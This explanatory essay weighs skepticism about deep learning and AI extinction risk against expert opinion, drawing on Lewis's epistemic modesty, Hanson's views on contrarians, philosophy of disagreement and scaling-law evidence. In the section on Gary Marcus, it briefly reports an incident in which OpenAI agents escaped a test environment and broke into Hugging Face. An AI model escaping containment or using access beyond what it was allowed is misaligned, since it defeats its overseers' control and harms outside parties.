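# Skepticism about deep learning and AI risk as disagreement with a whole field

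## Deep learning, its skeptics and the argument from expert opinion

Deep learning is a way to build artificial intelligence (AI) by training large neural networks on data instead of writing rules by hand. It produced ChatGPT and most other well-known AI systems. Some people fear that it could lead to human extinction, while others hold that neural networks have fundamental limits or that the danger is imaginary. Both groups are told to trust the experts.

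That advice favors neither group until someone finds out what the experts believe. A skeptical commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do) before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. The commenter argued partly from authority, saying that most AI experts seem to disagree with how most effective altruists think about AGI. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) But Fortune (2026) reported in September that the head of alignment at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Deferring to him would be a reason to fear AI. If AI researchers as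 a group would also reject a figure as low as 1 in 10,000 for AGI, the appeal to experts counts against the commenter.

### Neural networks, training and scaling

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A photograph or a passage of text goes in as a list of numbers. The first layer of the network multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing every negative one with zero. The next layer does the same to the results. Deep networks have many such layers. In a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, the last layer gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next.

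Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. A program gives the network an example with a known answer, such as a sentence with the next word held back, and computes a number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the output was. It then uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next example. The largest models train on trillions of words this way. Nobody writes in rules of grammar. No accepted theory predicts what the finished network will be able to do, and nobody can simply read it off from the weights. Practitioners, meaning people who build or study neural networks for a living, mostly find out by building a network and trying it, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about limits.

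Scaling means improving neural networks mainly by adding computing power, data and size. The idea gained ground because it kept working. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a network with 60 million weights in an image-recognition contest and got an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The main ideas behind their network were decades old. What they had that earlier researchers lacked was faster chips and over a million labeled pictures. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, put numbers on the trend for language models. They found that, given enough data, the loss falls as a power of the number of weights N:

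loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

Each tenfold increase in the number of weights therefore cut the loss by about 16%, and the curve showed no sign of levelling off over the range they measured. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. It could do tasks such as translation from a handful of examples in its input.

Optimists emphasize that the formula predicts a steadily falling loss, while pessimists emphasize that each equal improvement takes ten times the resources of the last. Both read it correctly. But the loss measures only how well the network predicts text, and the formula doesn't predict which abilities will appear at which point. The expectation that larger networks will keep getting more capable is therefore an extrapolation from a long run of successes. This is respectable evidence that a skeptic has to address, but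 it is not proof.

### Two kinds of skepticism

Capability skepticism is the view that neural networks cannot reach some important ability, or are near their limit. Risk skepticism is the view that AI poses little or no danger of human extinction or permanent loss of control. People often argue from the first to the second, reasoning that a technology with limited abilities is unlikely to take over the world. But neither view implies the other. Someone may expect networks to outdo humans at everything and trust engineers to keep them under control, while someone else may worry about networks because they think they are unintelligent.

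Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, said in an interview with Hoffmann, published as *'Not on the Best Path'*, that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". In November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he still described the systems as unreliable and poor at following instructions. He also thought the industry's finances were falling apart, though he admitted that the high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. But after OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an unreleased model, Marcus accepted in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the system could be a real step toward AGI. He thought it could also be a clever use of proof-checking software in a field where a computer can verify the answers, and that OpenAI had published too little for anyone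 to tell.

Gary Marcus keeps passing on warnings about AI. On August 31, 2026, Brangham and Norris of PBS News published an interview with him about an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of a closed test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Marcus called it alarming. He mostly blamed OpenAI's weak monitoring, but he also thought the agents were "fundamentally not actually that smart", so nobody could count on them to understand an instruction not to steal credentials. On this account, the limits of the technology are part of the danger. Nine days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about extinction. Marcus shared the warning in *Two dire warnings* (2026). He called it a plausible firsthand view of how people at those companies think,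 but said that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do anytime soon. At the end of September he was on television again, in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

Marcus does not believe in the extinction scenario, at least for now. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, but not the shorter statement about extinction that followed it. He told an interviewer that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk" (Taipei Times, 2023), but that he was concerned about people building systems they could not control very well. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he granted that superintelligent machines will presumably exist eventually, but denied that machines are trying to take over or will be soon. He complained that nobody had carefully explained how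 a superintelligence that wanted to kill people would manage to kill everyone. He also thought a decade of doom talk had made things worse by drawing investors' money to the companies building the technology. Marcus is therefore a capability skeptic and, on extinction, close to a risk skeptic, but he still wants criminal liability for companies whose agents cause harm.

### Lewis's argument for deferring

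Marcus disagrees with many people who build these systems. Whether such disagreement should lower a person's confidence is an older question, and Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, gives a strict answer in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He defends a strong form of epistemic modesty, the policy of letting the opinions of equally or better informed people largely decide one's own credence (how probable one takes a claim to be, as a number between 0 and 1). On his view, a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally able person.

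He starts with two people, Adam and Beatrice, looking at a tree. They are epistemic peers, meaning they are equal in everything that bears on getting the answer right. They have discussed the question, and each has heard all of the other's reasons. Adam's credence that the tree is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4.

Now a third person, Oliver, has to give a credence. He has never seen the tree. He has only the two numbers and the fact that Adam and Beatrice are peers. Lewis's answer is 0.6, because Oliver has no reason to lean toward either of them and the midpoint gives the smallest expected error. A little arithmetic bears this out. Suppose the credence that the evidence really supports is equally likely to be Adam's or Beatrice's. If Oliver answers x, his expected squared error is

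½(x − 0.8)² + ½(x − 0.4)² = (x − 0.6)² + 0.04

This is smallest at x = 0.6, where it equals 0.04. Siding with Adam or Beatrice doubles it to 0.08. Over ten thousand trees, Oliver would do better by splitting the difference than by favoring one of them.

The argument depends mainly on its next step. Adam and Beatrice know everything that Oliver used. Adam may think Beatrice underrates the leaf shapes as evidence, but she thinks he overrates them, and since they are peers, the two explanations are equally likely. They have the same evidence, and what it supports cannot depend on which of them you are. So each should move to 0.6 as well.

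Adam has looked at the leaves and Oliver has not, but Lewis argues that Adam's 0.8 already reflects everything Adam noticed. If Adam takes the average and then nudges it upward because the leaves still look oaky to him, he counts them twice.

More people make the case stronger. When many people guess the number of sweets in a jar, the average usually beats nearly every individual guess. If the errors are independent, the expected error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guessers, so the average of ten guesses has about a third of the error of one guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. The independence matters, and Lewis admits that people often get their beliefs from one another. People who know more than oneself should get more weight, up to nearly all the weight. Lewis compares a layman's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and the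 sundial adds nothing once one has read the clock. In practice, his rule is to find the expert class for the question, the group whose opinion is the sensible standard, and to believe what it agrees on. Where it does not agree, he recommends little confidence in any answer.

Lewis concedes that straight averaging is not quite the right formula, and one of his footnotes gives a counterexample from Hal Finney. Someone tosses two coins. You see that the first is heads, another person sees that the second is heads, and each of you honestly reports a credence of ½ that both are heads. The average is ½, but either of you would have reported 0 after seeing tails, so you can now both be certain that both coins are heads. When people hold different evidence, the right answer can lie well outside the range of their opinions. Lewis treats this as a rare case and expects that a better formula would still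 give an answer near the middle. Most philosophers who study disagreement also do not accept a version of modesty this strong, so a consistently modest person should apparently give it up. Lewis makes an exception for the rule itself and calls the exception inelegant.

Lewis also points out that if everyone defers and then reports the deferential number, opinions get counted more than once. Suppose Adam stays at 0.8 and Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6. Charlie, whose own view is 0.4, ought to average the three original views, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which gives about 0.53. But he hears 0.8 and 0.6, so he gets 0.6, having counted Adam's view one and a half times. Lewis's remedy is for people to keep two numbers. A person's credence "by my lights" reflects only how the evidence looks to that person, and it is the more useful one to share. The credence all things considered also takes in everybody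 else's view, and it is the one to act on. With two numbers, a researcher can spend years on an unpopular idea and argue for it as well as possible while admitting that it is probably wrong. Lewis thinks progress needs such people. A critic of neural networks could work this way, and so could someone who expects them to cause a catastrophe.

### How the argument came to be aimed at people worried about AI

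Lewis wrote for effective altruists and for the rationalists, an overlapping online community interested in reasoning well, and he thought both were far too sure of themselves. His list of the topics where he saw this most included free will and macroeconomics, but not AI. The connection to AI is an earlier debate in the same circles about the "Modesty Argument", which holds that two honest reasoners who disagree should both move to the average of their views. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries*, the economist Robin Hanson seemed to accept it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to spread the fear of extinction from AI, did not.

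Hanson's best-known remark on contrarian views, in *Contrarian Excuses*, followed an argument with Yudkowsky. A contrarian view here is a view about the facts that most of the relevant experts reject. Hanson held that such views are on average less accurate than standard ones, and that an honest contrarian should admit that a neutral outsider will rate them lower, though perhaps high enough to be worth a closer look. Contrarians who want more than that, he argued, should point to evidence outsiders can see that people like them tend to be right. Hanson was not writing about AI, but a commenter under the post applied his argument to it, saying that computer scientists and AI researchers tended to reject arguments for AI risk or find them exaggerated, and that most of the support came from philosophers and other non-experts.

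Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, quoted Hanson's remark and tried to live up to it. In *Is my view contrarian?* (2014), he compared his own belief that AGI would most likely turn out extremely badly with a new survey of the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and conceded that he was "somewhat out of sync" with them. He cautioned that he had not yet seen the full results, and he doubted that people who work on present-day methods had thought much about the long run. But he also admitted, against his own interest, that he seemed unusually pessimistic even among people who had thought long and hard about AGI and whose judgment he respected.

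Others on both sides of the debate used the opinions of AI researchers more combatively. The blog essay *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered one critic's list of unworried scientists with a list of eminent AI researchers who were worried. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, attacked the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger famous, for relying on surveys of AI researchers, and then ran a survey of his own. Of the 80 who answered, none expected superintelligence within ten years and a quarter answered "never", according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that the book owed its influence to its explanation of the problem, which Etzioni had not addressed.

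Yudkowsky defended his position in a book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, which blames much expert error on institutions that reward the wrong things. Hanson, in *Why Be Contrarian?*, agreed that individuals can sometimes beat official advice for that reason, for instance by buying index funds. But he did not think this meant a reader can pick the winner when experts disagree with one another. To do that, the reader has to be a better judge than the experts in the dispute, not just than the public, and Hanson saw no evidence that Yudkowsky's methods make anyone that good a judge. He also noticed that people on nearly every side of every dispute believe that they care about the truth and their opponents care about status.

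This reasoning applies whichever way the dissenter leans. It applied to Muehlhauser in 2014 because the researchers in that survey were less alarmed than he was. If the relevant experts now give extinction a serious probability, as the senior staff that Fortune described do, then the person who calls the risk imaginary holds the contrarian view, and Hanson's request for outside evidence applies to that person instead. How much evidence that person needs depends on how much the experts would have to be wrong about.

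## What makes a disagreement with experts narrow or sweeping

Suppose a nurse thinks that one trial of a blood-pressure drug reached the wrong result because the investigators left out the patients who stopped taking it. She accepts the other trials, the statistics behind them and the rest of medicine. Her neighbor thinks that all of medicine is wrong and that doctors prescribe drugs only because drug companies pay them to. For the nurse to be right, doctors need only have made one mistake, which she can point to, but for her neighbor to be right, nearly all of them must have been wrong about nearly everything for generations.

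The nurse's disagreement is a narrow departure from expert opinion: it requires the experts to be wrong about one thing, for a stated reason. Her neighbor's is a sweeping departure, which requires most of a field to be wrong about many things or to be incompetent at its own subject. Most disagreements fall somewhere in between, and four questions help to place them:

1. How many accepted findings must be false for the dissenter to be right?
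2. How large a share of the informed people must be wrong?
3. Is the supposed mistake one overlooked point, or general incompetence?
4. Is there independent evidence for the explanation of the mistake?

Lewis asks what kind of mistake the experts are supposed to have made and what shows that they made it, and philosophers of disagreement discuss how much the number of people on each side matters. This report adds a count of the findings that have to be false and combines the four questions into one test.

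### What each question measures

A measure of how sweeping a disagreement is should count only the findings that have to be false for the dissenter to be right. Suppose a forecast depends on five independent findings, each with a 0.9 chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Someone who thinks the forecast is badly founded needs only one of them to be false, and the chance that at least one is false is about 0.41. Rejecting a long chain of reasoning can therefore be a narrow disagreement. A disagreement is more sweeping when several lines of evidence each support the conclusion being rejected. Someone who denies that smoking causes lung cancer has to explain away studies that compared patients with healthy people, studies that followed smokers for decades, experiments on animals and the chemistry of smoke.

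The share of informed people who agree with you matters even when opinion isn't unanimous. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, the philosopher Katia Vavova (2014) imagines a hundred equally able people. If they split evenly and you know nothing else about how opinion is distributed, you should move toward suspending judgment. If seventy agree with you and thirty don't, you may still be fairly confident.

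Experts who have no opinion on a question don't belong on either side of it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made this point in *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he became interested in AI risk around 2007, people told him that no legitimate AI expert was seriously worried. He checked, and at the time that was mostly true, but no legitimate expert was specifically unworried either, because the subject wasn't their area. Someone who worried about AI in 2007 therefore contradicted hardly anybody, whereas someone who blames vaccines for autism contradicts a whole field, because autism experts have considered the question and think vaccines don't cause it.

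Muehlhauser's *Is my view contrarian?* quotes a rough test from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, for which disagreements should worry a dissenter. Karnofsky worried when most smart people thought he was "bonkers" about something, or when most people who had studied it more than he had, and who otherwise thought as he did, believed he was wrong. He worried less when most smart people thought he was merely wrong, or when those who called him bonkers worked in a clearly dysfunctional system with a bad track record.

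A dissenter may believe he has found one point the experts overlooked when he is really accusing them of incompetence. Lewis uses the example of the minimum wage. Introductory economics seems to supply a decisive argument against it: if a worker's labor is worth less than the legal minimum, the employer will fire him, and both lose. Yet in a poll of 38 leading American economists, opinion was about evenly divided on whether raising the minimum wage would cost low-skilled workers their jobs. These economists have surely not forgotten the introductory class. A student who thinks the argument settles the matter sees his objection as narrow, but it works only if half the profession cannot apply first-year material.

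Sometimes a dissenter's point is new. The dissenter can test it by showing it to the experts, and if they change their minds, it was as strong as the dissenter thought. Lewis passes on a suggestion for settling this with a bet, in which the dissenter and a doubter hire an expert to read the dissenter's work. If the expert's view moves substantially toward the dissenter's, the doubter pays the fee. Otherwise the dissenter pays.

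An explanation of the experts' mistake also needs evidence from outside the dispute. The nurse's neighbor cannot show that money corrupts doctors by pointing out that doctors disagree with him. He could cite evidence that companies influence research, and Alexander says practically every psychiatrist accepts that drug companies do so to some degree. But this evidence is about products that somebody profits from, so it gives no reason to doubt that hand-washing prevents infection. Even for drugs it has limits, since, as Lewis remarks, a company that only wants favorable results will get them more easily if its drug works.

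Yudkowsky, whose *Inadequate Equilibria* blames bad incentives for much expert error, warned readers against seeing them everywhere. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World* he wrote that seeing the same vision wherever you look is "the same as being blind". An explanation that applies equally well to every field gives no particular reason to distrust any one of them. He also thought people mostly notice a broken institution without any theory, by reading specialists who describe the damage and listening to friends who have suffered from it.

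His own example in *Inadequacy and Modesty* is fairly narrow. He criticized the Bank of Japan for creating too little money, and imagined the reply that perhaps he, not the bank's professional economists, had failed to grasp the relevant considerations. His criticism required only that one institution had got one policy wrong. Some professional economists agreed with him, and he attributed the policy to the incentives of the people who ran the bank. A narrow disagreement can still be mistaken, so this doesn't settle whether he was right about Japan.

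### Confident, unpopular and merely new views

A person's confidence does not make a disagreement sweeping. David Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* compares two disputes over a restaurant bill. In the first, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both should become much less sure. In the second, the first friend does the sum on paper, checks it, and repeats it in several ways on a reliable calculator, always getting $43. The other, who seems to have worked just as carefully, still announces $45.

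Christensen thinks the first friend can stay nearly certain here. Two people who check such an easy sum so carefully almost never get different answers, so something strange has probably happened, perhaps that one of them is joking, lying or badly confused. The first friend knows he isn't joking or lying, and he would probably have noticed if he were confused, but he can't be as sure about the other friend. He is extremely confident, but only one sum is in dispute. Conversely, someone who gives a 2% chance to the sweeping idea that most of nutrition science is wrong hardly disagrees with the experts at all.

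Someone with an unpopular view may still agree with the experts. Alexander pictures a field as a pyramid with specialist researchers at the top, then researchers in neighboring specialties, then the people who write guidelines and edit journals, then journalists and practicing professionals, and the general public at the bottom. Different beliefs can prevail at different levels. By his account, researchers in the 1990s treated the idea that depression comes from a lack of the brain chemical serotonin as one theory about one aspect of the illness, while many patients believed that a simple shortage explained it. A patient who doubted the shortage explanation disagreed with the public, and perhaps with his own doctor, but agreed with the researchers.

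Alexander uses choline, a nutrient, as an example of a view that was merely new. He wondered whether anyone had tried it for bipolar disorder and found one very small study from 1996 with excellent results in a hard-to-treat form of the illness. Other papers had cited the study 110 times, but nobody seemed to have followed it up. Someone who thought choline deserved a proper trial would have had very little evidence, but would not have been contradicting any expert opinion.

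The homeopath is different, because every biologist who has considered homeopathy rejects it, and it could only work if much of chemistry were wrong. Alexander noticed that experts tend to attack such people fiercely and to treat more respectable contrarians with something close to boredom. A few specialists argued with the psychologist Irving Kirsch, who held that antidepressants do less than psychiatrists had believed, but they were calm and granted many of his points. Alexander admits that the strength of the reaction is an unreliable sign, because astronomers also ignore Time Cube, a website that claimed each day is four simultaneous days.

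A narrow disagreement with experts can grow into a sweeping one. Alexander thinks the temperament that leads people to challenge a field where it is wrong also leads them to challenge it where it is right. He says Kirsch went from arguing that antidepressants were less effective than people had thought to arguing that they were worthless for most patients. Being right about the smaller claim is only limited evidence for the larger one, which needs evidence of its own.

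### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose that a dissenter's view requires five accepted findings all to be false. The numbers that follow are invented, to show how the reasoning works. Let each finding have a 0.1 chance of being false, and let the findings be independent, so that learning about one says nothing about the others. The chance that all five are false is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in a hundred thousand. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the field has a shared flaw, such as a faulty instrument that everybody uses, and that the flaw would give each finding a 0.5 chance of being false. Within each of these two possibilities the findings remain independent. The chance that all five are false becomes

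0.05 × 0.5⁵ + 0.95 × 0.1⁵ = 0.0015625 + 0.0000095 ≈ 0.0016

The shared flaw raises the chance that any single finding is false only from 0.1 to 0.12, but it makes the chance that all five are false more than 150 times as large. It accounts for over 99% of that larger chance. The flaw matters much less to someone who rejects only one or two findings.

| Findings that must all be false | Chance if they are independent | Chance with a possible shared flaw | Part that comes from the flaw |
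|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0072 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0016 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.00005 | over 99.9% |

A sweeping disagreement, such as rejecting five of a field's main findings at once, depends on identifying a flaw that the findings share. Pointing out that each finding might be mistaken does little to support it, because five independent errors are so unlikely. The shared flaw must also be damaging enough. Even if it certainly exists, all five findings would be false only about 3% of the time if it gave each a 0.5 chance of being false, compared with 59% if it gave each a 0.9 chance. Proving that a field is biased is therefore usually not enough to show that its main conclusions are false.

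A dissenter can also look for evidence of a shared flaw by checking individual findings. The last column of the table gives the probability that the flaw exists once a given number of findings have turned out to be false. If independent checks overturn two findings, that probability rises from 5% to 57%, and the chance that a third finding is false rises from 12% to 33%. A single finding that survives a check lowers the probability of the flaw from 5% to under 3%. A dissenter who expects a whole field to be wrong should therefore be able to say which of its results will fail next, and should lose confidence if those results hold up.

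A broad charge against a field can be correct, as the replication crisis in psychology and medicine showed. Researchers repeated published studies and often failed to get the same results. Common practices, such as running small studies and publishing mostly positive results, affected many findings at once. In Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), Alexander recalls that in 2009 he thought he was defying the scientific consensus by worrying about this. He later found that John Ioannidis had published a famous critique of medical research in 2005, and that in a *Nature* poll 90% of scientists said there was a reproducibility crisis and only 3% said there was not. The people who established the charge were largely scientists, and they did it with failed replications that other scientists could check.

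Many experts are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, but they can easily do so if they share an assumption. The geologist J Harlen Bretz argued that an enormous flood had carved the scablands of eastern Washington state. His colleagues rejected this for decades because they assumed that landscapes change only slowly. For Bretz to be right, most of his field had to be wrong, but only about one landscape and for one reason, and other geologists could go and look at his evidence.

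Cases like Bretz's are rarer than popular stories suggest. Alexander checked the first ten names on a widely shared list of ridiculed scientists who turned out to be right, and he judged that two fit that description and two more half fit it. Most of the others had met with brief doubts or had early allies. The examiners of Svante Arrhenius, who proposed that dissolved salts split into charged particles, nearly failed his doctoral thesis, but it so impressed the leading chemist Wilhelm Ostwald that he traveled to Sweden to recruit Arrhenius.

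Alexander also admitted that his defense of scientific consensus risks being impossible to refute. If someone points to an old error, he can answer that science corrected it. If a few leading scientists object to a current belief, he can call that the start of a correction, and if nobody in the field objects, he can call the critic a crackpot. A defender of a field should therefore, like its critic, say in advance what result would show that the field has gone wrong.

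### Disagreements too wide to judge

All this makes a sweeping disagreement harder to defend than a narrow one. But some philosophical work on disagreement seems to imply that people who disagree with experts about nearly everything have less reason to doubt themselves than people who disagree about one thing.

The argument starts from a requirement that Christensen calls Independence. He holds that when people disagree, each must judge how reliable the other is without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Otherwise a person could always say, "My opponent denies my view, my view is true, so my opponent has made a mistake and I can ignore him." A non-expert could dismiss any number of people he takes to be experts this way. Under Independence, the nurse's neighbor may not hold it against doctors that they believe in drugs, and has to judge them on other grounds, such as their training or their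 record.

Vavova imagines that you disagree about abortion with three people. Ann agrees with you on every other moral question. Beth disagrees with you on many of them and is on the opposite side of politics. Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees with you on all of them. If you set aside the disputed questions, you still have plenty of evidence that Ann's moral judgment is as good as yours, much less evidence that Beth's is, and none that Clarisse's is. Ann's disagreement therefore gives you the most reason to doubt your view, and Clarisse's gives you the least.

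Vavova draws on the philosopher Adam Elga. In 2007 Elga defended giving equal weight to the opinions of equally good judges, as Lewis later did, but he held that this rule gives no definite answer in the widest disputes. In his analogy, someone who knows the singer Jennifer Lopez both in person and from the tabloids can set aside the tabloids and still say what he thinks of her. But nobody can set aside the beliefs that humans have bodies and that the Earth exists and still say what they think of her, because too many of their other beliefs depend on these. Similarly, a person who sets aside an entire moral outlook may have nothing left with which to judge someone who rejects it.

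The nurse shares the doctors' standards, so she has good reason to think they are competent and to take their disagreement as a sign that she has made a mistake. Her neighbor distrusts their training, journals and statistics. If he has to set all of that aside, he seems to have no way left to judge their competence, and so no reason to be troubled by their opinion. He would then escape the pressure to reconsider because he disagrees with them about more.

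Vavova does not accept that the neighbor may simply keep his belief. Having no reason to think that someone judges as well as you do is not a reason to think that they judge worse. Suppose you believe that an ice jam caused a leak in your office ceiling, and all you know about the person who disagrees is that he is human. He may be a Californian who has never seen snow, or he may come from Wisconsin and know more about ice than you do, so you cannot claim to be better placed to judge. In such cases the rule about disagreement neither requires you to change your mind nor shows that you are right. It covers only one kind of evidence, and the neighbor still has to account for the rest, including the people whom insulin keeps alive.

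Another philosopher, Nathan King, goes further. He thinks that a person who cannot tell whether he is better placed than his opponent has lost at least part of the justification for his belief. Vavova replies by distinguishing two rules. The stricter one requires you to revise your belief unless you have independent reason to think you are the better judge, while the milder one requires it only if you have good independent reason to think the other person is at least as good. She imagines Zelda, who disagrees with you about everything. Zelda disputes anything you could use to show that you are the better judge, so the stricter rule would make you give up all your beliefs just because she exists. Vavova concludes that the stricter rule brings back a general skepticism that isn't specific to disagreement.

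Her reply seems right, but it doesn't help the neighbor, whose situation differs from Zelda's. He and the doctors agree that people live longer when they don't die of infections, that broken bones should heal straight, and that someone who correctly predicts which patients will recover probably knows something. These shared beliefs are enough for him to check the doctors' record without assuming their theories are true. That record is a good independent reason to think doctors judge medical questions at least as well as he does, so even the milder rule requires him to reconsider.

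The objection also confuses the number of conclusions someone rejects with how far that person's standards of evidence differ from the experts'. One of Vavova's characters believes that the world will end tomorrow because a clairvoyant said so after reading tea leaves. He might accept nearly everything else that scientists say, but he disagrees with them about what counts as evidence. The critics who started the replication crisis used the field's own statistics to reject many published results. Elga's point protects only people whose standards of evidence are entirely different, so it does not protect someone who rejects many findings but accepts the ordinary ways of checking them.

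Disagreement about standards may give another reason for doubt. In *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement*, Simon Barker argues that discovering a disagreement gives people evidence about the practices that formed their beliefs, as well as about the beliefs themselves. How they should respond then depends on whether they have grounds to trust those practices. On this view, someone who learns that nearly everyone who studies a subject uses a different method has reason to re-examine their own. Lewis is suspicious of anyone in this position. He thinks an explanation of expert error so general that it leaves the dissenter without equals should worry the dissenter most of all, and he compares such a person to Moses coming down from Mount Sinai.

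If someone rejects all the ordinary ways of telling who is reliable, nothing in Christensen, Elga or Vavova obliges them to give weight to the experts. The arithmetic of a shared flaw gives them no reason to either, because it assumes that each finding is probably true. But an outsider deciding whom to believe does not have to adopt that person's standards. Like Oliver in Lewis's story of the oak tree, the outsider can compare the two parties and their records, and will usually find the experts' record better.

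### How to count findings

The number of findings depends on how one describes them. "Vaccines work" can count as one finding, one for each disease, or one for each of the many trials. Someone who wants to make a critic look extravagant can divide the experts' view into hundreds of claims, and the critic can put them all into one sentence and say that only one thing has to be wrong. If, for illustration, each finding independently had a one in ten chance of being false, going from five findings to ten would reduce the chance that all are false from one in a hundred thousand to one in ten billion.

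Allowing for dependence in the calculation removes part of the difficulty. If a critic's opponent lists the same trial twice in different words, the two entries must be true or false together, so the chance that both are false is still 0.1, not 0.01. If the calculation also allows for a shared flaw, going from five findings to ten in the example lowers the probability by a factor of about 32, instead of a hundred thousand when the findings are treated as independent.

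But critics and defenders of a field will disagree about how strongly its findings depend on one another. When two laboratories get the same result, one person may see independent confirmation and another may see the same faulty method used twice. Lewis observes that beliefs form dense webs, in which each one bears on many others, and that people usually agree on which way a piece of evidence points but not on how much it should count. Nobody can count the findings in such a web exactly, so a critic who has to reject seven is not reliably in a worse position than one who has to reject five.

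Some disagreements with experts can be compared without counting the findings each one rejects. If one person rejects everything that another rejects and more, the first person's view cannot be the more probable, because two claims are never more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Suppose a nurse rejects the result of one trial, and her neighbor rejects every finding in medicine, including that one. The neighbor's view is at most as probable as the nurse's. This reasoning applies only when one disagreement contains the other. The view that neural networks cannot reason and the view that AI will never endanger humanity conflict with different claims, so the rules of probability alone don't determine which departs further from the experts.

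When critics say a field is mistaken, one can ask whether the alleged flaw has left evidence that the other side would recognize. The critics of psychology could point to experiments that had failed to replicate, and Bretz could point to the scablands. Someone who says that a field has deceived itself, and can cite only the field's conclusions as proof, has no comparable evidence, whether they dispute one conclusion or a hundred.

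## Which experts a skeptic has to answer to

To compare a critic's record with the experts' record, we first have to decide who the experts are. This is usually easy in medicine, but the long-term effects of AI have no profession of their own. At least four groups have some claim to be the expert class. Practitioners know how neural networks behave. AI safety specialists, who study how advanced systems could go wrong and how to prevent it, have spent the most time on the arguments about extinction. Trained forecasters have shown that they can predict other things. Cognitive scientists and linguists study reasoning and language, which AI companies hope to reproduce. A view is contrarian only relative to some expert class, so a skeptic's view can be unusual among practitioners but common among linguists.

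### Explosives experts and physicists

Lewis admits that his advice to defer is hard to apply when two groups both look like the relevant experts. Suppose someone in the early 1940s asks whether there will soon be explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Explosives experts would generally have said no. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build an atomic bomb, would have said yes. The explosives experts understood chemical explosives, but the bomb got its energy from splitting atomic nuclei. A person who deferred to them would have followed Lewis's advice and reached the wrong answer.

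Lewis suggests asking which field the question is about, in this case physics. One can also ask whether the two groups have talked to each other and, if so, who changed their minds. If they haven't talked, a third party with access to both may have had to choose between them, as the American and German governments did when they acted as though the physicists were right. Lewis concedes that this begins to look like judging the question for oneself, which deference was supposed to make unnecessary.

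Lewis also mentions astronomers who thought space travel was infeasible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but had no expertise in whether anyone could build a machine that produced it. Lewis suggests working out for oneself which considerations bear on a question, then deferring to the experts on each one about how much it counts.

The question of whether AI could cause extinction also divides into questions for different experts. Whether a network can learn to write working software is a question about networks, while whether such a system would pursue goals its makers never intended is a question for safety specialists. How quickly hospitals or armies would rely on it depends on those institutions. Whether a system that passes a reasoning test reasons as people do is a question for cognitive science. A linguist's authority on what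 it means to understand a sentence does not extend to whether next year's model will be able to hack into a bank, nor does a practitioner's authority on training extend to how governments would respond.

Investors' role is the closest to the one the two governments played. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, note that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. They warn that the biggest spenders are often the companies making the boldest claims, and that each may be spending mainly for fear of falling behind. The spending is also a bet on what AI can do, and it is little evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

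### Specialists in AI safety

In *Is my view contrarian?*, Muehlhauser asked who the experts on the effects of AGI were and distinguished two kinds of expert. Some reliably perform better than other people at the relevant task. Others, whom he called "scholastic experts", know the arguments and evidence that people usually bring to a subject. He classed the people who studied the effects of AGI, plausibly including himself, as scholastic experts. As far as he knew, they had no special record of predicting AI, or even of predicting politics and technology a year or two ahead.

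He also suspected that they had selected themselves. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away is unlikely to build a career on it. Most specialists in the arguments for and against God believe in God, but nearly all of them did so before they knew the arguments. One commenter drew the same conclusion about specialists in dangerous AI. Another replied that parents raise children in a religion, whereas nobody teaches a five-year-old about AI risk, so people have to meet the arguments before they can believe them. (A third brought up the *Terminator* films.)

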